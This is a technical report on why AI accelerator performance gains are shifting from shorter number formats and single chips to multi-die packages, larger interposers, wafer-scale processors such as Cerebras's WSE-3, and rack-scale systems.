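# The shift of AI accelerator performance gains from single chips to rack-scale systems

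## Dies, packages, racks and the end of gains from shorter number formats

An AI accelerator is a processor for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running a neural network. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. For about a decade, accelerators gained much of their speed by computing with shorter numbers, going from 32 bits to 16, then 8, and 4 in the newest generations. There is little left to cut, so vendors now also build larger machines by joining several pieces of silicon in one component, dozens of components in one rack, and multiple racks over optical links.

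### From a multiplier to another rack

A language model's activations are the intermediate values it computes on its way to the next word. The circuit that multiplies an activation sits on a die, which is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the activation is stored beside it in a memory of a few kilobytes. Reading a 32-bit word from that memory takes about 5 picojoules, as Nvidia's chief scientist William Dally showed in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). Reading the same word takes 50 picojoules from a large memory spread over the die and 640 from a separate memory chip. These figures are for an old manufacturing process, so the ratios matter more than the amounts. Most of the difference comes from the distance the data travels. Dally said in his lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that 45 of the 50 picojoules go into carrying the address to the right memory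 bank and the data back.

A package is one or more dies and their memory, mounted as a single component, and is usually what a vendor sells as "a GPU". In Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, the memory stacks deliver about 3.4 terabytes per second to the die. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives delays of a few to tens of nanoseconds and total bandwidths of up to tens of terabytes per second for traffic that stays within a die, package or board.

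Large models have to be split across several packages. Xu and colleagues calculate that the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 16 bits each, need at least 13 H100s. To produce each word, the packages exchange activations and partial results within a scale-up domain, a set of accelerators connected by a fabric much faster than the data-centre network. Nvidia's fabric, NVLink, gives an H100 a total bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second and a package of the later Blackwell generation 1.8 terabytes per second. Xu and colleagues put the time for a collective, a communication step involving a whole group of accelerators, at a few to tens of microseconds. That is roughly a thousand times the nanosecond delays on a die, though the two are not strictly comparable because the collective's time includes launching the operation and synchronising the group.

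A domain may occupy only part of a rack, the cabinet in which a data centre mounts its equipment, or extend over several racks. Nvidia's H100 server is a domain of eight accelerators. The company's NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell packages in one rack as a single domain. A rack-scale system is a product like the NVL72, which a vendor designs and sells as one machine.

The activation has to cross the scale-out network to reach an accelerator outside its domain. This network uses InfiniBand or Ethernet and can connect many thousands of machines. Current high-end adapters carry 100 gigabytes per second per port, and several accelerators may share one. The data usually passes through more than one switch, where it can wait in a queue, so the delay is longer and harder to predict than within the domain. This slows any computation whose next step needs results from every accelerator involved.

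### Peak FLOP/s and the length of a number

Vendors advertise an accelerator by its peak FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it would perform per second if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Real programs run well below the peak. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a range of 20% to 70% of peak for training. All rates below are dense, meaning they do not count operations the hardware skips.

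A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude and a mantissa that holds its digits. The area of a multiplier grows with the square of the mantissa's length because, as in long multiplication, the circuit combines every bit of one mantissa with every bit of the other and sums the results. *BFloat16* (Wang and Kanwar, 2019) uses this rule to explain Google's 16-bit format, bfloat16, which keeps the eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format, FP32, but only seven mantissa bits. A bfloat16 multiplier takes about half the area of one for the standard 16-bit format, FP16, which has ten mantissa bits, and an eighth of the area of an FP32 multiplier. Dally's energy figures fit the rule. Multiplying 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying 8-bit integers takes 0.2, so cutting the length to a quarter cuts the energy to about a sixteenth. The energy for addition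 is much closer to proportional to length, at 0.1 picojoules for 32-bit integers and 0.03 for 8-bit integers.

On datasheets, halving the length of the number format roughly doubles the peak rate, whereas the square law alone would quadruple it. An H100 peaks at about 495 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) in TF32, Nvidia's substitute for FP32 in matrix work, at 990 in FP16 and at 1,980 in 8-bit formats. This is probably because multipliers are only one part of the circuit. The wires and memories that feed them shrink only in proportion to the length. The adders may hardly shrink at all, since accelerators sum products in a longer format than they multiply in. Google's chips, for example, multiply in bfloat16 and accumulate in FP32.

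Shorter number formats can speed up a model by reducing data movement, even when the arithmetic stays the same. Google's TPUs multiplied in bfloat16 whatever format the programmer chose, but storing values in that format too made the company's reference models between 4% and 47% faster, with a geometric mean of 13.9%. Shorter formats also reduce the number of packages a model needs. The method that gives 13 H100s for Llama 3.1's weights at 16 bits gives 7 at 8 bits and 4 at 4 bits.

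The sequence of formats is clearest in Nvidia's flagship accelerators. The rates here are in teraFLOP/s per package and come from Epoch AI's hardware data.

| Accelerator | Format step | Dense FP32 peak, ordinary units | Highest dense FP16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | FP32 | 3.9 | none |
| P100 (2016) | FP16 | 11 | 21 |
| V100 (2017) | FP16 in matrix units | 16 | 120 |
| A100 (2020) | TF32 | 19 | 310 |
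| H100 (2022) | FP8 | 67 | 990 |
| B200 (2024) | FP4 | 62 | 2,200 |

Dally says Nvidia introduced 16-bit support in about 2015, one generation before the P100, but the P100 is the first accelerator for which Epoch AI lists a 16-bit rate. The FP32 rate rose about 16-fold in twelve years but fell slightly between the last two rows, even though a B200 has two dies and an H100 has one. Nvidia had evidently stopped devoting additional silicon to FP32.

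Shorter number formats explain only part of the gains in the right-hand column. The jump from the P100 to the V100, both using 16-bit numbers, came with the introduction of tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Dally calculated that a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction, compared with 1.5 for a single 16-bit multiply-add. A tensor-core instruction on the V100 performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions, so this overhead falls from twenty times the energy used for arithmetic to about a fifth of it. Dally still ranks number formats as the largest single source of Nvidia's gains since 2012, contributing a factor of 32 to a total gain of 5,000 times.

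### The trend per chip and the adoption of new formats

Epoch AI found that the performance of AI hardware, measured in 16-bit operations, has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Tensor cores and shorter number formats brought further gains. At 36% a year, performance would grow about 30-fold in eleven years, but it grew about 560-fold from the K20X at 32 bits to the B200 at 16 bits.

The published series runs from a 2008 gaming card to 2025 accelerators and includes chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Intel, Amazon, Huawei and several smaller Chinese firms. The underlying database holds over 180 accelerators. Epoch AI includes a chip if developers used it to train a notable model or if its maker clearly built it for machine learning. It takes the rates from datasheets and excludes CPUs.

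The data behind the 36% mix two kinds of rate. The 16-bit series lists the H100 at 130 teraFLOP/s, the rate of its ordinary units, but lists the B200 at 2,200, its tensor-core rate. AMD's MI300X has the same problem. Some of the newest points therefore already include the tensor-core gain, which is supposed to come on top of the 36%. When Epoch AI introduced the database, it put the growth in raw operations at around 20% a year. However, the 2023 study found the same doubling time of 2.3 years for FP32 across 45 accelerators, and tensor cores do not affect that series. It seems reasonable to treat 36% as a fair long-run average but to be wary of it as a description of the last few years. The trend also includes the B200's second die, so the "chip" being measured has become larger as well as faster.

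Chips also offer peak rates in a new format well before most developers train in it. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) tracks the formats used to train notable AI models released since 2008. FP16 and bfloat16 were each in limited use within two years, in half of new models around the third year and the default within five. If FP8 follows the same course, it will be the standard for training by about 2028, about six years after the H100 offered it. Four-bit training might follow, though Epoch AI notes that keeping it stable remains a challenge.

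This evidence is thin for a forecast, because it rests on two completed cycles and Epoch AI could identify the training format for only 272 of 837 models. The format is most often unknown for recent high-profile models, whose developers publish little. These models are also the most likely to adopt a format early, so the true lag at the frontier may well be shorter. Even so, an accelerator's peak FP4 throughput is a poor guide to how fast it trains a model in its first years on the market. Inference can use short formats sooner, because a developer can convert the weights after training.

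### Below four bits

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings. A fourth would leave two bits, which can represent only four values, compared with sixteen for four bits. If one of the two bits is used for the sign, only one remains for everything else.

Four-bit formats already work only with additional techniques. A plain four-bit format would cover the range of a layer's weights too coarsely, because most weights lie close to zero and a few lie far out. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, splits the numbers into groups of 16 and gives each group its own scale factor, so that the format's sixteen available values cover only the range that group needs. Developers can also clip the rare extreme values and use the available steps for the range where most weights lie. According to Dally, four bits with the best cut-off come close to the accuracy of six.

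NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, which adds half a bit per number and brings the total to 4.5 bits. The same scheme with two-bit numbers would use 2.5 bits per number, so storage would shrink by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. Numbers this coarse could plausibly need a scale factor for every 8 values, which would raise the total to 3 bits and lower the factor to 1.5. The arithmetic units would also gain less, because the circuits that apply the scale factors and sum the products would not shrink with the multiplier.

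Dally is more optimistic. He told his Singapore audience that number formats could go "quite a bit less than four bits" and hinted at methods in Nvidia's coming GPUs that he could not discuss. He also pointed to arithmetic coding, a compression technique that can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. His employer sells these products, but he also knows its unreleased designs, so his view deserves some weight. However, this kind of compression mainly reduces the data to store and move. The hardware would presumably have to unpack the numbers before multiplying them, so the peak rate would not rise. Dally granted that going beyond FP4 will be harder than going from FP32 to FP16, which he called "really easy". Another full doubling from shorter formats looks doubtful, though smaller gains are likely.

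### What vendors can still add

Better manufacturing still helps, but Dally credits it with only a threefold gain between the 28-nanometre process of 2012 and Blackwell's 4-nanometre process. The remaining methods mostly increase performance by using more silicon and electricity, whereas a shorter number format gets more operations from the same amount of each.

A vendor can put more silicon in a package or more packages in a domain. A single die cannot grow much further because lithography machines print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so Nvidia built Blackwell from two dies close to that limit. Nvidia also expanded its domains from eight packages in a server to 72 in a cabinet. Adding packages increases memory as well as arithmetic, and memory has grown more slowly. In the 2023 Epoch AI study, memory capacity and bandwidth per accelerator doubled only about every four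 years. Dally expects the pressure on bandwidth to grow, because a model that writes one word at a time for one user must reread all the weights it uses for every word.

Larger domains depend on better links. Copper cables carry 200 gigabits per second in the NVL72 only because the packages sit close together, and longer distances require optics or slower signals. The cabinet also has to power its components and remove their heat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a server with eight of them draws 11.3 kilowatts.

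Many measures and rules are still based on the single chip. Epoch AI's trend tracks performance per chip, companies give cluster sizes in GPUs, and export controls set limits per device. This made sense while most of the progress took place inside the chip. What such figures capture is less clear when a vendor can double the dies in a package, or connect nine times as many packages at full speed, without making any single die faster.

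## Packages that join several full-size dies

### Why a die cannot keep growing

Lithography machines limit a single die to 858 square millimetres, a cap engineers call the reticle limit. The machine projects light through a patterned mask, the reticle, onto a coated wafer, and one exposure covers a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware. It then shifts the wafer and prints the same pattern in the next field. Wires do not normally run between fields, and the manufacturer saws the wafer apart along the gaps, so a die has to fit inside one field. Whole-wafer processors are the exception, because their makers add wiring across the gaps.

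Every wafer also has defects, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random with an average density D, a die of area A has A × D defects on average. The share of dies with no defect, called the yield, is

Y = exp(−A × D)

Doubling a die's area squares its yield. At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 8 square centimetres yields about 45% and one of 16 square centimetres about 20%.

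Splitting the large die in two saves wafer area only if the vendor tests the smaller dies first and joins those that work. Each smaller die works 45% of the time, so both dies in an untested pair would work only 20% of the time, the same as the single large die. With testing, a vendor uses about 36 square centimetres of wafer for each working pair, compared with 79 for each working 16-square-centimetre die.

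This comparison overstates the gain for GPUs, because they contain many copies of the same processing unit, and a vendor can put a few spares on each die and switch off faulty units. Nvidia counts 224 units on the two dies of Rubin, its 2026 successor to Blackwell. Assume that the units fill three-quarters of the area and that each defect there ruins one unit, while any defect in the remaining quarter, which holds parts such as the memory interfaces, ruins the die. If the vendor can spare one unit per 8 square centimetres, yield rises from 45% to about 72% for the smaller die and from 20% to about 59% for the larger one. The pair then needs only about 18% less wafer than the single large die. For GPUs, the size of the exposure field is therefore probably the main reason to use several dies, and yield a secondary one.

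### How a vendor builds the package

The manufacturer tests the dies while they are still on the wafer, saws them apart and discards the bad ones. It then places the good dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "Chip on Wafer on Substrate", because the chips go onto a wafer of interposers and each finished interposer then goes onto a substrate that connects it to the board.

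Some interposers are a single sheet of silicon, and others are an organic layer with coarser wires. A third type, CoWoS-L, is an organic layer with small silicon bridges where dies need dense wiring between them. Intel's competing EMIB-T also uses silicon bridges.

Tiny solder bumps connect the dies to the wiring below. Intel has validated a bump spacing of about 35 micrometres, down from 45 in a current server processor, which fits 65% more bumps into the same area. Below 25 micrometres, each bump holds so little solder that short circuits and missed contacts become much more likely, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, a conference review by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). Hybrid bonding avoids solder by joining copper pads directly. TSMC reached 6 micrometres with this method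 in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). That spacing allows about 34 times as many connections per square millimetre as bumps 35 micrometres apart.

The dies exchange data over a die-to-die link, whose circuits sit along the dies' facing edges. Nvidia calls the link in Rubin the High-Bandwidth Interface but doesn't give its bandwidth or energy per bit in its description of the architecture. As a rough guide, Converge Digest (2025) lists AMD's figures for the MI350 series as 5.5 terabytes per second between dies, 8 to the memory stacks and 1.075 to other GPUs. The link between dies is about five times as fast as all the links to other GPUs combined. If each half of the package read half its data from the other half's memory, about 4 terabytes per second would cross the link, which is within its capacity.

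Dies joined by a fast link still behave somewhat differently from a single die. AMD's newer MI455X has 192 megabytes of second-level cache, split equally between two large base dies. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* explains that a processing unit above one base die cannot use the cache on the other, although it could in the two previous generations. Software that needs the same data on both sides may have to keep two copies in cache, which leaves less room for other data.

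Once the parts are in place, the manufacturer mounts the interposer on its substrate, attaches the cooling hardware and tests the whole package. Repair at this stage is difficult, so one bad connection can waste two good dies and all their memory. TSMC reports that its yield, the share of packages that work, is over 98% for its largest current packages and up to 99% for some products. A package with two compute dies and eight memory stacks has ten parts to attach, so a 98% yield implies a success rate of about 99.8% per part. At that rate, the yield for a package with 30 parts would be about 94%. This assumes that attaching a part gets no harder as the package grows, which is doubtful.

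### Current and planned packages

Nvidia and AMD divide their silicon differently. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts Rubin's transistor count 62% higher than Blackwell's, and the Blackwell count in this table is calculated from that figure.

| Package | Compute dies | HBM stacks | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2, near the reticle limit | 8 | about 207 billion |
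| Nvidia Rubin | 2, near the reticle limit | 8 | 336 billion |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, as shown in March 2026 | 4, near the reticle limit | 16 | not published |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, as later reported | 2 | 8 | not published |
| AMD MI455X | 8 smaller dies on 2 base dies | 12 | 320 billion |

Rubin keeps Blackwell's layout and moves it to a newer manufacturing process. Each die has its own memory channels and its own connection to NVLink. Nvidia announced a memory bandwidth of up to 22 terabytes per second, 2.8 times Blackwell's. The final specification is 19.2, according to the Russian-language ServerNews article *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*. The article also lists NVLink bandwidth as 3 terabytes per second, down from 3.6, and the arithmetic rates as unchanged.

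Rubin Ultra was to be Nvidia's first product with four large dies. Nvidia showed it in March 2026 with a terabyte of memory and a 2027 release date (Shilov, *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*). Within weeks, the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that the foundry was still planning for two dies (cited in TrendForce, *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints*, 2026). At the end of June, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version over "manufacturing execution concerns". The two-die replacement would have about half the computing power per package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*.

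Nvidia has not clearly confirmed or denied the change. When asked in July about a delay to the rack for Rubin Ultra, a representative said "Our roadmap is intact" and gave no details, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). Nvidia has also announced Rubin HPC, a processor for scientific computing due in 2028 with more than 50,000 cores. Rubin has 28,672 cores on two dies, so Rubin HPC would presumably need four. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) makes this inference and still describes Rubin Ultra as a four-die product. The reports of a two-die design are unofficial, but they come from two outlets and give similar reasons. It seems more likely than not that the 2027 product will have two dies and that Nvidia's first four-die package will come later.

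AMD uses smaller compute dies and stacks them. In the MI455X, four compute dies sit on each of two base dies, which hold cache and the wiring between units. Hybrid bonding joins the two layers. CoWoS-L then connects the base dies to each other, to two input-output dies and to the memory, as Tom's Hardware describes. Small dies yield well. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a 1-square-centimetre die would yield 90% even without spare units. AMD can also choose a manufacturing process for each type of die, as in the MI350 series, where it used a 3-nanometre process for the compute dies and a cheaper 6-nanometre process for the base dies. However, this approach makes assembly longer and adds joints that can fail.

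Huawei's Ascend 910C is closer to Nvidia's approach, with two large compute dies in one package. Chipmakers can join dies this way without the newest manufacturing process, but a package made on an older process will need more silicon and power for the same work.

### Larger interposers and what limits them

The area of the interposer determines how many dies and memory stacks fit in a package, and manufacturers measure it in multiples of the reticle field. TSMC started with 1.5 reticles in 2016 and reached 3.3 by 2025, according to TechPowerUp (2025). It now makes interposers of 5.5 reticles (TSMC, 2026). It plans to produce a 14-reticle version with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks in 2028, followed by a larger one in 2029. Tom's Hardware lists an intermediate version of 9.5 reticles for 2027. Intel claims more than 6 reticles for EMIB-T today and more than 12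 by 2028.

TSMC's largest interposers grew by about 14% a year between 2016 and 2026, and they would have to grow by about 60% a year to reach the planned 14 reticles in 2028. TSMC has shortened its development cycle for CoWoS from about two years to one, which makes the plan more credible, but the reported change to Rubin Ultra is a reason for caution. The four-die version would have needed 7.5 to 8 reticles, according to an unconfirmed figure from Taiwanese media that AI Gossip (2026) reposted. This is well above the size now in production but within the size planned for 2027. Even if TSMC keeps to its schedule, a customer may not want to risk a major product on an interposer size in its first year of production.

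Wccftech attributes the change to expected problems with warping and yield. Silicon expands less than the organic substrate when heated, so a package bends as it cools after soldering. The edges of a larger package bend further out of line, and bumps there may fail to connect. At Intel's booth, Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in a test package of 240 by 240 millimetres, the area of about 67 reticles. TSMC's process is also harder to control because shortages have led buyers to get the same material from several suppliers, and its mechanical and thermal properties vary between them.

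The wafer's round shape is another constraint. TSMC makes the interposers on wafers 300 millimetres across, and a 14-reticle interposer has an area of about 12,000 square millimetres. Only three square interposers of that size fit on a wafer, covering about half of it. Intel's approach avoids this problem because its small bridges sit in a rectangular panel.

Larger packages also produce more heat than ordinary cooling can remove. TSMC tested a package with four heater dies, eight memory stacks and an interposer of 3.3 reticles, using water at 40°C. With a conventional lid and a cold plate, the package could dissipate 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts at flow rates of one to two litres a minute. Removing the lid raised this to between 2.5 and 3 kilowatts. Increasing the flow beyond four litres a minute made little difference in either case, because the paste between the silicon and the metal limited how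 quickly heat could pass. TSMC then etched small pillars into the back of the dies and let the water flow directly over them, which removed 5.3 kilowatts at eight litres a minute.

AMD's MI355X is rated at 1.4 kilowatts, so a package with twice its silicon at the same speed would draw about 2.8 kilowatts. That is more than the lidded test package could handle, though a larger package could dissipate somewhat more because it would spread the heat over more area. Direct cooling could remove the extra heat, but it needs seals that hold while the package bends and expands. TSMC's test package passed its moisture and leak tests, but those tests do not show how well such seals would last over years in a data centre.

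TSMC has nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years and still cannot meet all the demand. The Tribune reports that TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027. Two years of growth at that rate would multiply the interposer area TSMC can produce by about 3.2. If every customer moved from 5.5 to 14 reticles in that time, the number of packages would rise by only about 27%, although each would contain many more dies. TSMC also expects shortages of memory and of the insulating film used in substrates, and larger packages need more of both.

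The last constraint is the length of the dies' outer edges. Connections to memory and other packages leave a die near its edge, and joining dies uses up some of that edge. Two full-size dies joined along their longer edges have an outer perimeter of 170 millimetres, and four in a two-by-two block have 236 millimetres. Going from two dies to four therefore doubles the arithmetic capacity but lengthens the outer edge by only 39%. Four dies in a row would have 274 millimetres of outer edge, but data travelling between the two ends would have to pass through the middle dies.

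Faster memory makes this harder, because the HBM4 used in Rubin has twice as many connections per stack as HBM3. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that memory interfaces and related circuits already take up about 16% of the area of Rubin's dies. One remedy is to move some of these circuits into the bottom layer of the memory stack. Marvell, a chip designer, claims its version reduces the area these circuits need on the accelerator by about 60%. The same reduction would free nearly a tenth of the area of Rubin's dies. Nvidia has announced custom memory for Feynman, the generation after Rubin, probably for similar reasons. Moving these circuits would help more than adding compute dies when memory access limits a model's speed.

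### Why a second die differs from a shorter format

A second die doubles the peak rate, much as halving the width of the number format does, but it needs twice the silicon and, at the same clock speed, about twice the power. Operations per joule therefore stay roughly the same, as does the peak rate per square centimetre of wafer, apart from the savings in yield.

From the H100 to Blackwell's B200, the dense FP16 rate per package rose by a factor of 2.2, according to Epoch AI's figures, but the number of dies doubled, so the rate per die rose by only about 11%. Individual dies can still improve, as they did in Rubin. Nvidia puts Rubin's NVFP4 training rate at 35 petaFLOP/s per package, which ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026) gives as 3.5 times Blackwell's. Lockwood's online hardware notes list 35 petaFLOP/s as the dense rate. Rubin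 has the same number of dies as Blackwell and 1.6 times as many transistors, and part of the gain comes from each tensor core doing twice as much work per clock cycle.

Adding dies to each package hardly changes the total peak computing rate of a data centre with a fixed power supply. A site that can power 1,000 two-die packages could power about 500 four-die packages at the same clock speed, with the same total peak rate. However, power rises faster than clock speed, because higher speeds usually need a higher voltage. A vendor can therefore get more operations per joule by running more dies at a lower clock speed, but the silicon for each operation then costs more.

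The main benefit is that communication between the dies is faster and uses less energy. When a model's weights fill the memory of four dies, a single package lets those dies exchange results over a few millimetres of fine wiring. If the dies are split between two packages, data passing from one package to the other has to leave the interposer and cross the board, where links are slower and use more energy per bit. Wccftech expects Nvidia to make up for the loss of the four-die Rubin Ultra by putting pairs of two-die packages on the same board. The four dies would then have the same peak rate as in the original design. A model would run about as fast as before if each pair of dies worked mostly on its own, but more slowly if it often moved data between the pairs.

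## Wafer-scale processors and systems built on a wafer

A manufacturer can also exceed the reticle limit by leaving the wafer whole. The printed fields stay together as a single processor, so the connections between them need no solder bumps or interposer. Cerebras Systems has built processors this way since 2019. TSMC is developing a different approach that places finished dies on a wafer-sized carrier.

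### How Cerebras turns a wafer into one processor

Cerebras's Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), released in 2024, is a square of silicon 21.5 centimetres on each side. According to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), it consists of 84 fields in a grid of 12 by 7, so each field covers about 550 square millimetres. Cerebras runs wires across the scribe lines, the gaps where a manufacturer would normally saw the wafer apart. Every field has the same layout because the wires at its eastern edge have to meet those at its neighbour's western edge.

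The fields contain 900,000 working cores. Each core has an arithmetic unit, a router and 48 kilobytes of SRAM, the fast memory that other processors use for caches. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) explains that the router exchanges 32-bit messages with only the four neighbouring cores. A message to a distant core passes from router to router. *MeshRT* (2026) gives the array as 762 by 1,172 cores, so a message between opposite corners makes more than 1,900 hops. If each hop takes one nanosecond, about one clock cycle, the trip takes roughly 2 microseconds. The fastest collectives between separate packages take close to the same time, so software benefits from the wafer's wiring only if it keeps most traffic local.

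A processor this large would have about 46 defects at the density used earlier, 0.1 per square centimetre. Cerebras therefore builds 970,000 cores and enables 900,000 of them. Each core covers only about 0.05 square millimetres, so a defect destroys very little of the processor. The spare cores far outnumber the likely defects, probably because routing around a fault also takes some good cores out of use.

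To route around faulty cores, Cerebras orders a special set of masks for the upper metal wiring layers of each batch of wafers. One set can serve a batch because wafers within a batch vary less than wafers from different batches. Xie and colleagues report that nearly all the wafers are good enough to use, but that the extra masks add materially to the wafer's basic price of about $20,000. Makers of ordinary dies do not have this extra cost.

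Power has to enter through the face of the wafer. The WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts at roughly 1 volt, or about 25,000 amperes, which is far too much current to carry inwards from the edges through thin metal layers. A circuit board behind the wafer holds 84 converters, one for each field. A flexible connector carries their current into the silicon and absorbs the difference in thermal expansion between the board and the wafer. A copper cold plate presses against the opposite face, and water flows through channels in its back. The plate can slide against the wafer, so the difference in their thermal expansion does not crack the silicon.

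In August 2026 Cerebras announced the WSE-3 Turbo, the same design at twice the clock speed. The CS-4 rack holds three of these wafers, whereas the earlier CS-3 system had one. Cerebras has not published the Turbo's power draw. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) estimates about 54 kilowatts per wafer. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, put the rack at 125 to 135 kilowatts, or 42 to 45 per wafer.

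### Comparison with a Blackwell package

Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOP/s for the WSE-3. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this is a sparse FP16 figure and that the company has disclosed no dense equivalent. Xie and colleagues state that Cerebras assumes it can skip seven of every eight operations, which makes the dense rate 15.6 petaFLOP/s. The table's Blackwell column combines the B200's arithmetic rate with the memory capacity of the later Blackwell Ultra and assumes a power of 1 kilowatt.

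| | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo | Blackwell package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area (mm²) | 46,225 | 46,225 | about 1,700 |
| Main memory | 44 GB SRAM | 44 GB SRAM | up to 288 GB HBM |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 21,000 | 43,000 | about 8 |
| Dense FP16 peak (teraFLOP/s) | 15,600 | 31,000 | 2,200 |
| Power (kW) | about 25 | 42 to 54 | about 1 |
| TeraFLOP/s per mm² | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| TeraFLOP/s per watt | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 2.2 |

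The WSE-3 has about a quarter of the Blackwell package's peak rate per square millimetre and per watt. SRAM occupies half of the wafer's area, and the small cores that help the wafer tolerate defects use their space less efficiently than a GPU's large matrix units. Blackwell also gains from shorter number formats. Xie and colleagues give a dense FP4 rate of 13.5 petaFLOP/s for one B300, a Blackwell Ultra package, which is close to the FP16 rate of the entire WSE-3.

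The wafer's advantage is memory bandwidth. Each core can read 16 bytes from its own memory and write 8 per clock cycle. At 1 gigahertz, 900,000 cores together move 21.6 petabytes per second, which matches the published figure. No single core can read the wafer's full 44 gigabytes of memory at that speed, so the software must place each piece of data beside the core that will use it.

This bandwidth matters most in decode, the phase of inference in which a model produces tokens (words or parts of words) one after another. For a single user, each two-byte (16-bit) weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is one operation per byte read. The WSE-3 can perform about 0.74 operations for every byte its memory delivers, so in principle the memory can keep all its arithmetic units busy. A B200 can perform about 275, so its units would be idle more than 99% of the time.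 GPU operators avoid this by batching many users' requests and reading each weight once for the whole batch, but each user then gets tokens more slowly.

### Models that do not fit on one wafer

At 4 bits per weight, a wafer's 44 gigabytes can hold at most 88 billion parameters. That leaves no room for the KV cache, the data a model keeps about the text it has already processed. Xie and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs around 20 wafers for a context of a million tokens and around 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The 40-wafer installation would cost over $20 million. A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra packages has about 20 terabytes of memory, enough for the same weights and more than 19 terabytes of cache.

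Connecting wafers is also harder than connecting GPUs. A WSE-3 has 150 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to the outside, a sixth of what NVLink gives one Blackwell package in each direction. Bandwidth is limited because the wafer's 84 fields are uniform. To add more input and output circuits at the edge, Cerebras would have to print them in every field, and those in the middle would waste area and leave holes in the mesh of cores. The Turbo's higher clock speed doubles the bandwidth to 300 gigabytes per second, still a third of Blackwell's.

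The links between wafers are too slow for splitting every layer of a model across them, because the wafers would have to combine their results at each layer. Cerebras instead uses pipeline parallelism, in which each wafer holds several consecutive layers and passes only activations to the next wafer. It split Llama 3 70B across four wafers this way. A pipeline of 20 wafers needs at least 20 groups of requests in progress to keep every wafer busy, and each group's KV cache takes up more of the scarce SRAM.

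The delay between wafers is less of a problem. Each transfer on the CS-3 takes 5 microseconds, so 20 wafers add about 0.1 milliseconds per token, out of the 1 millisecond available at 1,000 tokens per second per user. Cerebras (2026) claims that the CS-4, whose direct links take 2 microseconds per transfer, can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models of more than 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, a 10-trillion-parameter model would fill at least 114 wafers, and transfers between them would add about 0.23 milliseconds per token. The claim is therefore plausible in terms of link delay, but it is extrapolated from internal tests, and the 38 racks needed to hold the wafers would draw about 5 megawatts.

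For training, the weights can stay outside the wafer. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an external store called MemoryX that sends each layer's weights when the wafer needs them. This works because each transfer of weights is used for a large batch of training text. In decode, the store would have to resend the weights for every token, and filling a WSE-3's memory through its external links takes about 0.3 seconds.

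Newer manufacturing processes will not add much SRAM. Capacity rose from 18 gigabytes in the first engine to 40 in the second but only to 44 in the third, and SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since the 5-nanometre process used for the WSE-3. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras plans to stack DRAM, a denser but slower memory, on the wafer in its CS-6 system. Bonding a second layer across a whole working wafer is untried at this scale, and Xie and colleagues doubt both the plan's timing and its feasibility.

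### Inference speeds and large deployments

Most published speeds come from Cerebras. In August 2025 the company reported 3,000 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. A year later it claimed more than 4,400 per user for the same model on the CS-4, according to StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*. In May 2026 it claimed 981 tokens per second for the much larger Kimi K2.6 on the CS-3, 6.7 times the speed of a GPU cloud, according to *Cerebras Systems*, a page on the aggregator gentic.news. The company's announcements for gpt-oss-120B and the CS-4 give no batch sizes, so they do not show how many users could get these speeds at once.

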